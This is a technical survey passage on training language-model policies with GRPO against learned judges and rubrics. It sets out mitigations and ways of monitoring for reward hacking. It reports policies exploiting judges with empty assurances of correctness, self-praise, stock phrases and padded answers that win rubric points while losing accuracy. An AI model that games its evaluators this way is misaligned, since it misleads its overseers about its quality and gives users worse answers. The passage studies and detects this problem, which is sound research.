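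Tied scores are another problem. One of their judges checked only whether the policy stated the right decision. It soon gave every answer full marks, so 137 of the 150 training steps produced no learning signal. A developer can check for this by scoring groups of answers from the starting policy and measuring both the share of pairs within a group that have equal scores and the share of groups in which all scores are equal. If six of eight answers score 0.8 and the others score 0.6 and 0, then 15 of the 28 pairs are tied, but the group still produces an update.

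The format of the judge's verdict affects the number of ties. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained policies on medical and scientific questions with rubrics. Rating each criterion from 0 to 10 instead of true or false reduced tied pairs in all eight settings. The 0-to-10 ratings led to better policies in 10 of 16 comparisons, and in seven of eight with the larger judge.

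With that larger judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false verdicts in all four settings, so judgement accuracy did not predict which policy would be better. The two accuracy scores are not quite comparable, because a rating that is one point off counts as 90% right, while a true-or-false verdict is either right or wrong. Many of the differences between policies were also small compared with the variation between runs, and the final grader came from the same model family as the larger judge.

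Tie rates don't reliably predict how well the trained policy will score either. In one setting, removing the judge's written critique raised the share of groups with all-equal scores from 6% to 39%, yet the trained policy scored about as well as before. A high tie rate is a reason to check the judge's format, and its clearest effect is wasted computation.

Scoring all criteria in one call is cheaper than scoring them separately, but Zhang and colleagues found that it was usually less accurate. Batching made their smaller judge more lenient, especially on criteria early and midway through the rubric. In one scientific setting, it raised the share of groups whose answers all received the same score from 5% to 25%. The researchers also judged each fixed answer five times and found that batching made verdicts less repeatable in seven of eight settings. In a separate test, they checked whether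 stricter or more lenient wording changed the verdict. Neither test needs labels, so a developer can run both on every answer in the audit.

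## Changing the judge, the reward or the update to limit exploitation

If an audit suggests that the policy will exploit the judge, a developer can change the judge, the reward, or how the algorithm uses the judge's scores. A KL penalty works much like stopping training early, because it limits how far the policy moves but not the direction, which other methods try to change.

### Changes to the update

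#### Dropping the standard deviation

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, introduced Dr. GRPO, which removes two divisions that bias GRPO. Dividing by the standard deviation gives extra weight to very easy and very hard questions. Dividing each answer's contribution by its length penalizes longer wrong answers less per token. For example, an advantage of −1 contributes −0.01 per token in a 100-token answer, but only −0.001 in a 1,000-token answer. Removing both divisions stopped wrong answers from growing steadily longer. Liu and colleagues used rewards from rule-based checks, so their results are not evidence about learned judges.

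With an accept/reject judge, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation reduces the effect of rare verdicts. According to Bay and Yearick's algebra, the length of a GRPO update is proportional to the standard deviation of the verdicts, and without the division it is proportional to the square of the standard deviation. A group of eight with one accepted answer then produces an update 44% as long as that of an evenly split group, compared with 66% under GRPO. This reduces the damage from a single false acceptance, but the model also learns less from a single correct solution to a hard problem.

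Leaving out the division does not remove a consistent bias. Baldo and colleagues had left it out in the run where nearly every story ended up containing the word "galactic".

The most favourable outside measurement comes from image generation. Sun and colleagues trained the 12-billion-parameter model FLUX.1 Dev on a mix of CLIPScore and a model of human preferences. They tested it on GenEval, which checks whether the requested objects, colours and positions appear in the picture. Standard GRPO lowered the score from 0.66 to 0.54, while their method raised it to 0.67. Their method divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch instead of the group's, and raises each score's distance from the group mean to a power above 1. With a power of 2, a gap ten times smaller would count a hundred times less.

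Because the new method makes both changes at once, the result does not isolate the effect of dropping the group's standard deviation. The power also increases the influence of any bias that is large compared with the real differences in quality. On the long prompts of a second benchmark, the generator's score fell from 69.2 before training to 65.7 with GRPO and 68.3 with the new method.

#### Skipping groups with little spread

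DAPO discards groups whose answers all get the same score. This makes better use of the batch but doesn't remove any judge error from the updates, because those groups produce no update anyway. Sun and colleagues suggest also filtering out prompts whose answers get nearly equal scores, but leave this for future work.

A developer who tries it needs a threshold for the spread of scores within a group. One option is to have the judge grade the same answer several times and use the spread of those scores, since differences within a group that has less spread are mostly noise. This would not catch a small bias that the judge repeats every time. It is also of little use with accept/reject verdicts, because the smallest nonzero spread in a group of eight occurs when one verdict differs from the other seven, and that one answer may be the only correct solution.

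#### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer knows how often the judge accepts right and wrong answers, simple arithmetic can remove the average effect of its mistakes. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, replace each verdict $r$, which is 1 or 0, with

$$\hat r = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}} = \frac{r-\mathrm{FPR}}{J}$$

For the earlier judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, an accepted answer gets a reward of 1.15 and a rejected one gets −0.38. Right answers then average 1 and wrong answers average 0, as they would with a perfect judge.

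On its own, this correction has no effect under GRPO, because it only shifts and rescales the scores. El Mansouri and colleagues therefore also replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be if all the verdicts were correct. They calculate this estimate by subtracting the variance that the judge's errors add. If 40% of the answers are right, the two changes together raise the expected gap in advantage between right and wrong answers from 1.30 to 2.04, the same as with a perfect judge.

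Two small policies were trained on GSM8K with Dr. GRPO, using each of two reward models as an accept/reject judge, and accuracy was measured with the answer key. The correction raised accuracy for all four combinations of policy and judge, by 2.3 to 6.7 percentage points. The largest gain was for Llama-3.2-1B, from 52.5% to 59.2%. On programming problems, with a judge that accepted 53% of wrong answers, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

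These gains may not come from removing errors. Dr. GRPO has no standard deviation to correct, and El Mansouri and colleagues used one pair of error rates for all prompts, so the correction multiplies every advantage by the same number, $1/J$, which is 1.70 for the judge behind the largest gain. Leaving the verdicts uncorrected and multiplying the learning rate by 1.70 and the KL coefficient by 0.59 would give the same training objective. In a test with artificial noise, Llama-3.2-1B reached 71.0% with corrected noisy verdicts but 65.7% with perfect ones. The correction cannot add information that perfect verdicts lack, so better-tuned training is a plausible explanation. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction also acts as regularisation.

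The GRPO results are also uncertain. The full correction raised accuracy by 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two reward models. But correcting only the verdicts, which should leave the advantages unchanged, lowered accuracy by 3.7 points with one model and raised it by 0.8 with the other. If those differences are variation between runs, the gains from the full correction are within the same range.

The method also needs error rates that are accurate and remain so during training. El Mansouri and colleagues measured them once, before training, on about 1,500 examples. They created the wrong half of these by altering correct answers, for instance by changing the numbers, so the measured false-positive rate may not apply to the mistakes the policy makes. Training can also change the rate, as in Wang's GSM8K experiments, where one judge's false-positive rate more than tripled. If the false-positive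 rate exceeds the true-positive rate, a correction based on the old figures still reinforces wrong answers.

Knowing the rates exactly would not fix a systematic error. If the judge above always accepts a certain kind of wrong answer, each such answer gets a corrected reward of 1.15, while right answers average 1, so the policy still gets more reward for writing those wrong answers.

#### Scoring each answer twice

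A second score for the same answer can show where the first one is suspect. Tian, Li and colleagues (2026), in *STAR-GRPO*, compare the training judge's score $r$ with a second score $a$, called the anchor, and reduce an answer's influence when $r$ is much higher. In their experiment on medical questions, the weight was

$$w = \exp\!\Big(-2\,\max\big(0,\ \tfrac{r-a}{0.1} - 1.645\big)\Big)$$

An answer keeps its full weight if the training judge's score is no more than about 0.16 above the anchor. The weight falls to 0.49 at a difference of 0.20 and to 0.07 at 0.30.

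The weight has to be applied before normalisation, because an inflated score also raises the group's mean and so lowers the advantages of the other answers. Suppose seven answers score 0 and one suspicious answer scores 1, with a weight of 0.1. The table uses a standard deviation that divides by $G$.

| How the weight enters | Advantage of the suspicious answer | Advantage of each other answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
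| Not at all | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| It multiplies the finished advantage | 0.26 | −0.38 |
| It enters the mean and standard deviation and multiplies the result | 0.84 | −0.12 |
| STAR-GRPO | at most 0.10 | between −0.014 and 0 |

STAR-GRPO computes a group centre that low-weight answers barely affect and limits the influence of extreme scores. It then multiplies each advantage by a factor based on the answer's own weight and the group's average weight. The group average matters when every answer looks inflated, because equal weights would otherwise cancel. The algorithm skips groups with too little total weight.

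In the medical experiment, GPT-4o-mini graded answers against a rubric as the training judge, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite gave the anchor score without seeing the rubric. A third model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, had no part in training and graded the finished policies on difficult HealthBench questions. It gave the STAR-GRPO policy 0.317 and the ordinary GRPO policy 0.271, although the training judge scored the GRPO policy slightly higher (0.564 against 0.549). Only STAR-GRPO was trained with the anchor score, so the comparison does not show whether the weighting produced the gain or averaging the two judges' scores would have worked as well.

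The training judge still scored the STAR-GRPO policy 0.23 higher than the independent grader did. Tian and colleagues prove that comparing the two judges' scores cannot reveal an error that raises both equally. The method also depends on the two judges using similar scales. If the anchor always scores 0.2 points higher, an answer keeps its full weight until the training judge overrates it by about 0.36.

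### Changes to the reward

#### Win rates within the group

Pref-GRPO, the image-generation method of Wang and colleagues, replaces scores with comparisons. A pairwise judge looks at every pair of images in a group and picks the better one. The reward for an image is its win rate, the share of its comparisons that it wins:

$$w_i = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,i \text{ beats } j\,]$$

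GRPO then normalises the win rates as it would any other scores. Wang and colleagues argue that choosing between two similar images is easier than scoring each one accurately, and that win rates ignore meaningless differences in score size.

A win rate from a biased judge is still biased. In the earlier example, four answers have qualities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the judge adds 0.5 to the worst one for its formatting. That answer then outscores two of the others, so its win rate is 2/3 and its advantage is 0.39, only slightly less than the 0.44 it gets from the scores. Win rates do limit the effect of a very large bonus. With a bonus of 10, the worst answer's advantage is 1.16 using win rates and 1.50 using scores.

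Win rates also don't stop small differences from becoming large advantages. If the judge ranks four nearly identical images consistently, their win rates are still 1, 2/3, 1/3 and 0. Any improvement has to come from more reliable comparisons or from ignoring the size of the differences.

Wang and colleagues tested these two changes separately on FLUX.1-dev. Their main benchmark uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to check whether images meet specific requirements from 600 prompts. Gemini's answers matched the majority judgment of five human annotators in 83% of 400 sampled checks.

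| Training reward | Main benchmark | GenEval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 61.30 | 62.92 |
| Scores from the reward model UnifiedReward | 63.62 | 67.28 |
| Win rates computed from those same scores | 64.32 | 68.13 |
| Win rates from a separate pairwise judge | 69.46 | 70.53 |

Converting the scores to win rates accounts for only 0.7 of the 5.8 points gained on the main benchmark, and the rest came with a different judge. The conversion also considerably reduced the drift towards dark pictures, a visible benefit that barely showed in the benchmark scores.

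The number of comparisons grows with the square of the group size. With eight images per prompt, computing the rewards took 7 seconds per step instead of 3. With 16, it took 22 seconds instead of 5.

#### Penalties that evolve during training

A fixed reward can't respond to exploits that appear during the run. Baldo and colleagues add penalties for them as they emerge. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent answers with their reward-model scores and looks for undesirable patterns among the answers that training is reinforcing. It can add one penalty at a time, and only if it finds the pattern in answers to at least two prompts. A smaller model checks every new answer against the active penalties, and the reward becomes

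$$r(x,y) = r_{\text{RM}}(x,y) - 0.5 \times (\text{number of penalties triggered})$$

The system drops a penalty once none of the sampled answers trigger it.

On the counselling benchmark, the policy trained with penalties peaked at 3.92 and finished at 3.80, 0.23 and 0.43 higher than with the reward model alone. On the creative-writing benchmark, it peaked at 62.1 and finished at 60.5, 3.2 and 5.7 higher. The benchmarks were separate from the reward models, so these gains are good evidence that the penalties improved the answers rather than just suppressing a few phrases. Both policies still finished below their peaks, so the penalties may have only slowed the exploitation.

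At the end of training on the reward model alone, over 90% of counselling replies contained at least one of the 20 patterns the penalties covered, and the average reply contained more than four. The penalties reduced that average to fewer than two. Patterns also spread to the policy's reasoning, which the reward model never scored. During creative-writing training without penalties, the share of reasoning texts that named the online forum used as the source of the prompts rose from 1% to 59%.

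The method can only respond to a pattern after it has appeared. Until a penalty covered replies beginning with "Okay", their share grew just as it did without penalties. Delay also matters because GRPO compares answers within a group, so a penalty that applies equally to all of them has no effect. The model that proposes penalties must also recognise the problem, which may be difficult when answers are fluent but contain subtle mistakes.

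#### Combining several rewards

Li and colleagues show that adding a second reward to discourage a known fault, such as excessive length, can cause exploitation even when each reward measures exactly what it should. They rewarded maths answers for matching the answer key and for being under 200 tokens long.

Suppose a bare guess is always short and is right 10% of the time. A full attempt is short and right 10% of the time, long and right 27% of the time, and otherwise long and wrong. If the reward is the average of a correctness score and a brevity score, the guess earns 0.55 on average and the attempt 0.235, so training favours guessing. Li and colleagues prove for a simplified model that this happens whenever the second reward (here, brevity) is easier to earn, the rule for combining the rewards treats both alike, and an answer gets credit for earning just one. It happens even if the policy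 starts out preferring full attempts.

Giving the length reward a smaller weight does not reliably prevent exploitation. When every answer to a hard prompt is wrong, the rewards differ only because of length, and dividing by the group's standard deviation cancels the weight.

Their solution, trust-anchored gating, gives credit for the second reward only if the answer also earns the main one, called the anchor. In the experiments, a wrong answer earned 0, a correct but long answer earned 0.5, and a correct, short answer earned 1. In the example above, the guess now earns 0.1 and the attempt still earns 0.235. The table shows results for Qwen3-4B on new problems.

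| Reward | Problems solved in at least one of four attempts | Average length in tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (starting model) | 7.6% | 497 |
| Correctness only | 63.4% | 310 |
| Average of correctness and brevity | 22.0% | 9 |
| The same average, with Dr. GRPO | 21.2% | 9 |
| 90% correctness, 10% brevity | 21.3% | 9 |
| Trust-anchored gating | 58.1% | 175 |

Gating lowers accuracy by 5 percentage points but makes the answers 44% shorter. To choose the main reward, Li and colleagues train the policy briefly on each reward alone and pick the reward that moves the policy least from its starting point, measured by KL divergence per token. This method picked correctness every time, but they acknowledge that a small drift does not prove that a reward matches what the developer wants.

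The main reward in these experiments was a rule-based check. If a learned judge replaced it, a short wrong answer that the judge accepted would earn the full reward of 1. Rubrics carry a similar risk, because a weighted sum of criteria lets the policy collect points for easy criteria while failing the essential ones. Awarding the other points only when the essential criteria are met might help, though the judge could still be wrong about whether they are met.

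### Changes to the judge

#### Larger judges

Larger judges often take longer to exploit, as in Gao and colleagues' overoptimisation curves and Wang's GSM8K runs, but size alone is not a reliable guide. Rentschler and Roberts (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base on GSM8K with judges from several model families. The reward was the log-probability that the judge answered "Yes" when asked whether the answer was correct. Accuracy peaked and then declined under judges with 3 and 4 billion parameters, but they report no decline under a 1.5-billion-parameter judge. Because the judges came from different families, this does not isolate the effect of size. A larger judge also needs more compute to score each answer.

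#### Ensembles

An ensemble combines the scores of several judges, usually by averaging them or taking a more cautious value when they disagree. If one of four judges overrates a pattern by 0.5 points, the average is only 0.125 points too high, but if all four do, the average is still 0.5 points too high.

Coste and colleagues argued in 2023 that ensembles of reward models effectively reduce exploitation, using experiments with synthetic preference labels. *Helping or Herding?* (2023), which used human labels, was more cautious because it found several real exploits that ensembles did not prevent. Researchers have since looked for versions that need less compute. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that share most of one network and methods that average the weights of several reward models into one. Sharing more of the network saves compute but probably makes the members' errors more alike.

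Rentschler and Roberts tested an ensemble of judges with a GRPO-style update that omits the standard deviation. They first used the policy as its own judge, and its accuracy rose from about 30% to over 90%, close to the result of training on the answer key. When they trained for much longer, accuracy collapsed while the reward kept rising, and the answers filled up with empty assurances that they were correct. Averaging the policy's verdicts with those of three frozen models from other families made the reward smoother, but accuracy still collapsed late in training, after the policy had found ways of writing that most of the judges accepted.

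Showing the judge a few correct answers helped more than using extra judges. When Rentschler and Roberts gave the judge the correct answer on 10% of the prompts, accuracy stayed stable, and with 1% it declined only slightly. Empty assurances presumably no longer increased the reward on those prompts, and the policy could not tell which prompts they were. This result comes from one small model on grade-school mathematics, with a judge that changed along with the policy, so it may not hold for a frozen judge or open-ended work.

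#### Retraining on the policy's latest answers

Retraining can teach the judge about answers missing from its original data. Singh and colleagues' results suggest that this helps, since judges trained on newer models' answers judged those answers more accurately. By contrast, updating the judge without new labels made little difference in Rentschler and Roberts's shorter runs, where the policy's judge was either a frozen copy of the policy or its current version.

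Baldo and colleagues tested retraining the reward model. They paired high-scoring answers from their counselling run that triggered no penalties with answers to the same prompts that triggered at least one. This gave about 15,000 new pairs, which they added to the original 30,000 or so. They then trained a new reward model and used it to train a policy from the start.

The benchmark score again rose and then fell while the reward-model score kept climbing. Most of the patterns the policy exploited were new. The test set had not revealed this, because the old and new reward models were almost equally accurate on it, at 78.5% and 78.6%. Evolving penalties again produced better results than the reward model alone.

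This is good evidence that correcting a list of known flaws once is not enough. It is weaker evidence against retraining in general, because Baldo and colleagues retrained the reward model only once and took the new labels from the penalties and the old reward model instead of from people. Repeated retraining with fresh human labels might do better, but it would cost much more.

### Costs and remaining failures

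| Method | Error it addresses | Added cost | Remaining failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dropping the standard deviation | Small score gaps that become large advantages | None | Consistent bias still moves the policy |
| Skipping groups with little spread | Noise among nearly equal answers | Some wasted samples | Misses repeatable bias and may discard useful prompts |
| Noise correction | Random errors at known rates | Labelled examples | Fails if errors are systematic or the rates change |
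| STAR-GRPO | Inflated scores that a second judge does not share | A second score for every answer | Misses errors that both judges share |
| Win rates within the group | Misleading sizes of score gaps | Comparisons of every pair in the group | A biased judge gives biased win rates |
| Evolving penalties | Visible patterns that spread during training | A check of every answer and regular reviews by a large model | Reacts late and misses subtle mistakes |
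| Trust-anchored gating | Easy extra rewards that displace the main one | A short training run for each reward | Passes on errors in the main reward |
| Larger judge | Errors that a more capable judge avoids | More compute for every answer | The policy can still exploit the errors that remain |
| Ensemble of judges | Errors that only some judges make | Several scores for every answer, or fewer with shared networks | The policy can find errors that the judges share |
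| Retraining the judge | Known flaws and unfamiliar kinds of answer | New labels, and a new policy run if training restarts | The policy can find new flaws |

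## Monitoring a run for scores that rise without better answers

Each of these methods leaves errors that the policy can exploit, so a developer has to check during the run whether the answers are getting better. The training judge's score can't show this, because under GRPO it rises both when the policy improves and when the policy exploits the judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, followed four training runs at the data company Scale AI. In every run, the training judge's score peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it, although two of the policies had stopped improving about halfway through.

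### What to record at each checkpoint

A checkpoint is a saved copy of the policy. At regular intervals, a developer can have the latest checkpoint answer a fixed set of prompts held out of training, and record four things:

- the training judge's score for these answers
- a reference score for the same answers, from a stronger judge or another method that plays no part in the reward
- the answers' length, formatting and most common phrases
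- the opinion of people who read a sample, including some of the highest-scoring answers

Both scores should come from the same answers, because otherwise the prompts or random sampling could cause a difference between them. Length and formatting are easy to measure, and people can use them to decide where to look, but they are weak evidence on their own. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs, answers became 4.1 times as long under a weak judge and 2.8 times as long under a strong one.

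In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical rubrics and had two judges grade its answers to difficult HealthBench questions every 20 steps. The training judge was GPT-4o-mini, and the reference judge was Claude Sonnet 4.6, which costs about 20 times as much per token. Both scores rose at first, but the reference score peaked at 31.2% near step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In a second run, on science questions, the reference score fell from 67.5% near step 200 to about 46% at step 600. Leaving a random half of each rubric out of the reward at every step reduced this fall from 21.5 to 16.4 points, so even the improved run needed monitoring.

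The directions of the two curves matter more than the distance between them. In a healthy run, a lenient judge may score every answer 30 points higher than a strict one, and the distance can even grow if the training judge gives more points for the same improvement in quality. Yang and colleagues argue that a fixed bias in either judge only shifts its curve by a constant, so it cannot make the reference score fall while the training score rises. This is true of a bias that affects all answers equally, but if the reference judge marks long answers down and the policy's answers grow longer, the reference score can fall without any loss of quality. Yang and colleagues accept that the curves alone cannot rule out reference errors that change with the policy, so they also examined the criteria that only the training judge had credited, and the answers themselves, which had become more uniform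 and template-like.

### Exploitation under a weak and a strong judge

Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 12,519 medical prompts and, in separate runs, on 19,806 science prompts, each with its own rubric. In each domain, one run used GPT-4o-mini as the training judge and the other used GPT-OSS-120B, a larger and more accurate OpenAI model, with otherwise identical settings. A panel of three frontier models from different developers, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, served as the reference. On the policy's answers before training, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria, while GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% in both domains.

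To measure exploitation, they compared the training judge's verdicts at consecutive checkpoints, 25 steps apart, on 300 held-out prompts per domain. A criterion is newly credited if the judge accepts it at this checkpoint but rejected it at the previous one. The exploitation rate is the weighted share of newly credited criteria that all three panel members reject:

$$\text{exploitation rate} = \frac{\sum w\,N\,J}{\sum w\,N}$$

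The sums run over all criteria of all prompts. $w$ is a criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the criterion is newly credited, and $J$ is 1 if the whole panel rejects it. Suppose the judge newly credits four criteria with weights of 1.0, 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, and the panel unanimously rejects one of the criteria weighted 1.0 and the one weighted 0.3. The exploitation rate is 1.3 out of 3.0, or 43%.

| Domain | Weak judge | Strong judge |
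| --- | --- | --- |
| Medical | rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28% throughout |

Under the weak judge, the panel's score for the medical policy rose from 0.25 to 0.38 by step 250, then fell to 0.36 by step 450. In science it rose from 0.30 to 0.36 and then levelled off. Larger policies had the same problem. When Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the weak-judge medical run with 14- and 32-billion-parameter policies, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 points.

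Because the rate describes recent changes, random errors make up a larger share of new credits once real improvement slows. If the judge rejects a criterion at one checkpoint and wrongly accepts it at the next, that counts as a new credit even if the policy has learned nothing. Some of the rise could come from the policy levelling off. On the other hand, the count may miss some wrong credits, because it leaves out every criterion on which the panel disagreed and the panel's members may share errors.

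Panel members agreed with human experts' labels only about as well as the strong training judge did, and only a few points better than the weak one. Mahmoud and colleagues scored each judge with macro-F1, which combines precision and recall and gives equal weight to passed and failed criteria. Panel members scored between 79 and 81, the strong training judge 80, and the weak one 76 in medicine and 75 in science. These scores are for ordinary answers from older GPT-4 models, which had not trained against either judge.

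The wrongly credited criteria also show human readers what to look for. A language model described why the training judge had failed in each of 53,447 cases, and another model sorted the descriptions. In 36%, the criterion had several parts and the judge accepted an answer that met only some of them. In 35%, the judge credited something the answer had left unstated, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mere mention of the topic. The proportions hardly changed over training or between judges, but the weak judge made about seven times as many such errors. A reader with little time could start with newly credited criteria that have two or more parts.

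As another check on the medical runs, GPT-4.1 graded answers to the same 1,000 HealthBench conversations every 50 steps. The score of the policy trained with the weak judge rose from 0.214 to 0.293 at step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. The paper describes this as losing a quarter of the gain, though the scores it lists give 19%. The policy trained with the strong judge reached 0.319 at step 350 and ended at 0.316. Stopping the weak-judge run at step 200 would have avoided a loss of 0.015, but its score would still have been 0.023 below the strong-judge policy's final score. Each setting had only one run, so chance in training may account for part of these differences.

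### A signal from the policy's own probabilities

Having three frontier models grade every criterion at every checkpoint is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper measure that needs no judge, the self-internalization gap, which compares the policy's behaviour with and without the rubric in view. They calculate it in four steps:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's instructions and sample ten answers to each of 300 held-out prompts.
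2. For each answer, compute the average log-probability per token that the policy gives it with the rubric in view, $\ell^{\text{cond}}$.
3. Remove the rubric and compute the same average for the same answer, $\ell^{\text{prompt}}$.
4. Average the difference over all 3,000 answers:

$$\Delta = \operatorname{mean}\big(\ell^{\text{prompt}} - \ell^{\text{cond}}\big)$$

The gap is normally negative, because the policy generated these answers with the rubric in its prompt and assigns them lower probability without it. If the averages are −0.95 without the rubric and −0.60 with it, the gap is −0.35, so removing the rubric makes a typical token about 30% less likely. A gap near zero means the policy generates much the same answers whether or not it has the rubric.

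Real progress on the criteria should move the policy's ordinary answers towards those it would write with the rubric in view, whereas tricks that only fool the judge should not. This comparison works only if the answers written with the rubric are good and stay good. Mahmoud and colleagues checked this in both weak-judge runs. In medicine, the panel scored these answers between 0.75 and 0.83 at every checkpoint, while the policy's ordinary answers never scored above 0.38. Even the untrained model did better with the rubric in view than any trained policy did without it.

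Within each run, the gap's correlation with the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, since any two curves that rise quickly and then level off will correlate. The timing is better evidence, because in all four runs the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. Under the weak judges the gap then levelled off or reversed, while under the strong judges it kept closing until the end.

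A developer can therefore stop when the gap stops closing. In the weak-judge medical runs with the three policy sizes, this rule chose checkpoints with panel scores at most 0.13% below the best. Choosing the checkpoint with the highest training-judge score gave panel scores 0.45% to 1.81% below the best. Even these larger differences in panel score were small, because the panel's scores varied little near their peak. Answer length does not explain the signal, because answers grew most in the weak-judge runs, where the gap stopped closing.

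### When the rubric leaves something out

The self-internalization gap uses answers written to satisfy the rubric as its target, so it can't reveal a fault in the rubric. Mahmoud and colleagues found one in the strong-judge medical run, where the gap had kept closing. They compared the final policy with the original model on 500 prompts, using the same three panel models as judges with and without the rubric. The judges preferred the final policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when they didn't. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale of 1 to 7.

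| Quality | Original model | Trained policy | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

This result fits Baldo and colleagues' objection that a rubric rewards only what its writers thought to include. About 90% of the rubrics' weight was on criteria for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a style of formatting, and less than 9% was on criteria for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

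Longer answers contained more false claims, mainly because they contained more claims of every kind. When the policy met more presence criteria on a prompt, the number of incorrect claims tended to rise (correlation 0.20), but the incorrect share of claims did not (−0.01). These are correlations, and Mahmoud and colleagues did not test whether changing the rubrics would prevent the decline.

Judging without a rubric isn't neutral either. Under their instructions, the judges rated conciseness and relevance, and were to score a long list with several errors below a short, accurate answer. A developer who values thoroughness more might not accept their verdict on length. The fall in factual correctness is harder to dismiss, and all three judges reported it.

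The overall rating still fell less under the strong judge than under the weak one, by 0.95 points versus 2.26 in medicine and 0.31 versus 1.65 in science. Even the strong-judge science policy, which came closest to matching its original model, won only 37.6% of the comparisons. The disagreement was smaller on HealthBench, where avoidance criteria carry 22.5% of the weight and the overall rating fell by only 0.24 points.

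A stronger judge using the same rubric would not have caught this problem, because the rubric-based scores favoured the trained policy. A developer who trains on rubrics therefore needs to compare the trained policy with the starting model occasionally, using judges or people who do not see the rubric.

### How quickly exploitation takes hold

In an ordinary run, nobody knows exactly when exploitation began, so it is difficult to say how often a developer should check. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to study this. One judge grades each answer against a rubric, a second looks for one particular feature, and the policy trains on

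$$r = r_{\text{clean}} + 0.5\,b$$

where $b$ is 1 if the second judge finds the feature and 0 otherwise. The clean score has errors of its own, but it excludes the added bias, so the experimenters can see when the two scores separate. As a check, two of the authors graded answers from 24 training steps by hand, and their scores differed from the clean judge's by an average of 0.095 on a scale from 0 to 1.

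The features were particular words, a warm closing phrase, praise for the answer itself, and a fixed three-part structure. Wang and colleagues tested each one on instruction-following prompts from the VerInstruct dataset and on HealthBench, with Qwen3-4B as the policy. They defined the start of exploitation as the first step where both the average bonus and the share of top-scoring answers with the feature passed set thresholds. Because any threshold is somewhat arbitrary, they tried 12 combinations and took the most common result. The lowest threshold for the average bonus was 0.08, which corresponds to 16% of answers earning the bonus.

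The policy exploited the bias in six of the eight settings:

| Prompts | Favoured feature | Odds ratio early in training | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HealthBench | warm closing | 1.02 | 68 | 68–79 |
| HealthBench | particular words | 0.91 | 91 | 91–95 |
| HealthBench | self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 460–466 |
| VerInstruct | particular words | 1.09 | 116 | 115–161 |
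| VerInstruct | three-part structure | 0.86 | 301 | 301–443 |
| VerInstruct | self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 478–492 |

The odds ratio divides the odds of finding the feature in an answer with a clean score above 0.5 by the odds of finding it in the other answers, so a ratio above 1 means the feature is more common in good answers. Wang and colleagues measured it over the first 60 steps, before any exploitation. On both sets of prompts, onset came earlier when the ratio was higher. They attribute this to training on the clean score, which already reinforces a feature that comes with good answers and discourages one that comes with bad answers.

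Six runs can't show that the odds ratio causes the difference. The starting policy's rate of writing the feature could also matter, as the work on exposure suggests. Wang and colleagues think the policy did not exploit two biases because warm closings are rare in answers to VerInstruct prompts and three-part structures are rare in medical answers. A short trial run can also look safe because exploitation may start late. The policies that learned to praise themselves showed no exploitation for more than 450 steps.

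Once it started, exploitation usually spread fast. In the HealthBench run that favoured particular words, the share of top-scoring answers containing them rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111. A developer who checked every 50 steps could miss the whole transition. The three-part structure spread much more slowly, probably because it is harder to write. When Wang and colleagues asked the untrained policy to use each feature, it produced the three-part structure 66% of the time and the others at least 95% of the time.

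These runs also show that the choice of reference score matters, because a general benchmark can miss damage that a test of the trained task reveals. The HealthBench policy that learned self-praise scored 36.1 on the benchmark, compared with 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training without the bias. The VerInstruct policy that learned self-praise lost 8 points on a test of instruction following. Its score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark on which a language model compares answers, rose slightly, from 10.3 before training to 10.5. Wang and colleagues suspect that the Arena-Hard judge gives higher scores to the same habits.

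### Searching the training log

A developer who has kept the answers and scores from a run can also work out afterwards when exploitation began. Wang and colleagues built a language-model agent to do this. It has access to the prompts, answers, rubrics and total scores at each step, but not the clean score or the bonus. It compares early answers with late ones, forms a hypothesis about what changed, counts the suspected feature at several steps, and narrows the search to the period when the feature became common.

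On the six exploited runs, the best version's estimates missed the reference onset by an average of 20 steps. Four estimates fell within the range given by the different thresholds, and the other two were 5 and 6 steps too early. The same model in a general coding agent was off by an average of 33 steps. A simpler monitor that read three answers at each of 16 evenly spaced steps, along with the policy's reasoning, raised no alarm in three of the six runs. Showing it the scores did not help. Each search by the best agent used about 1.7 million tokens and cost about 5 cents.

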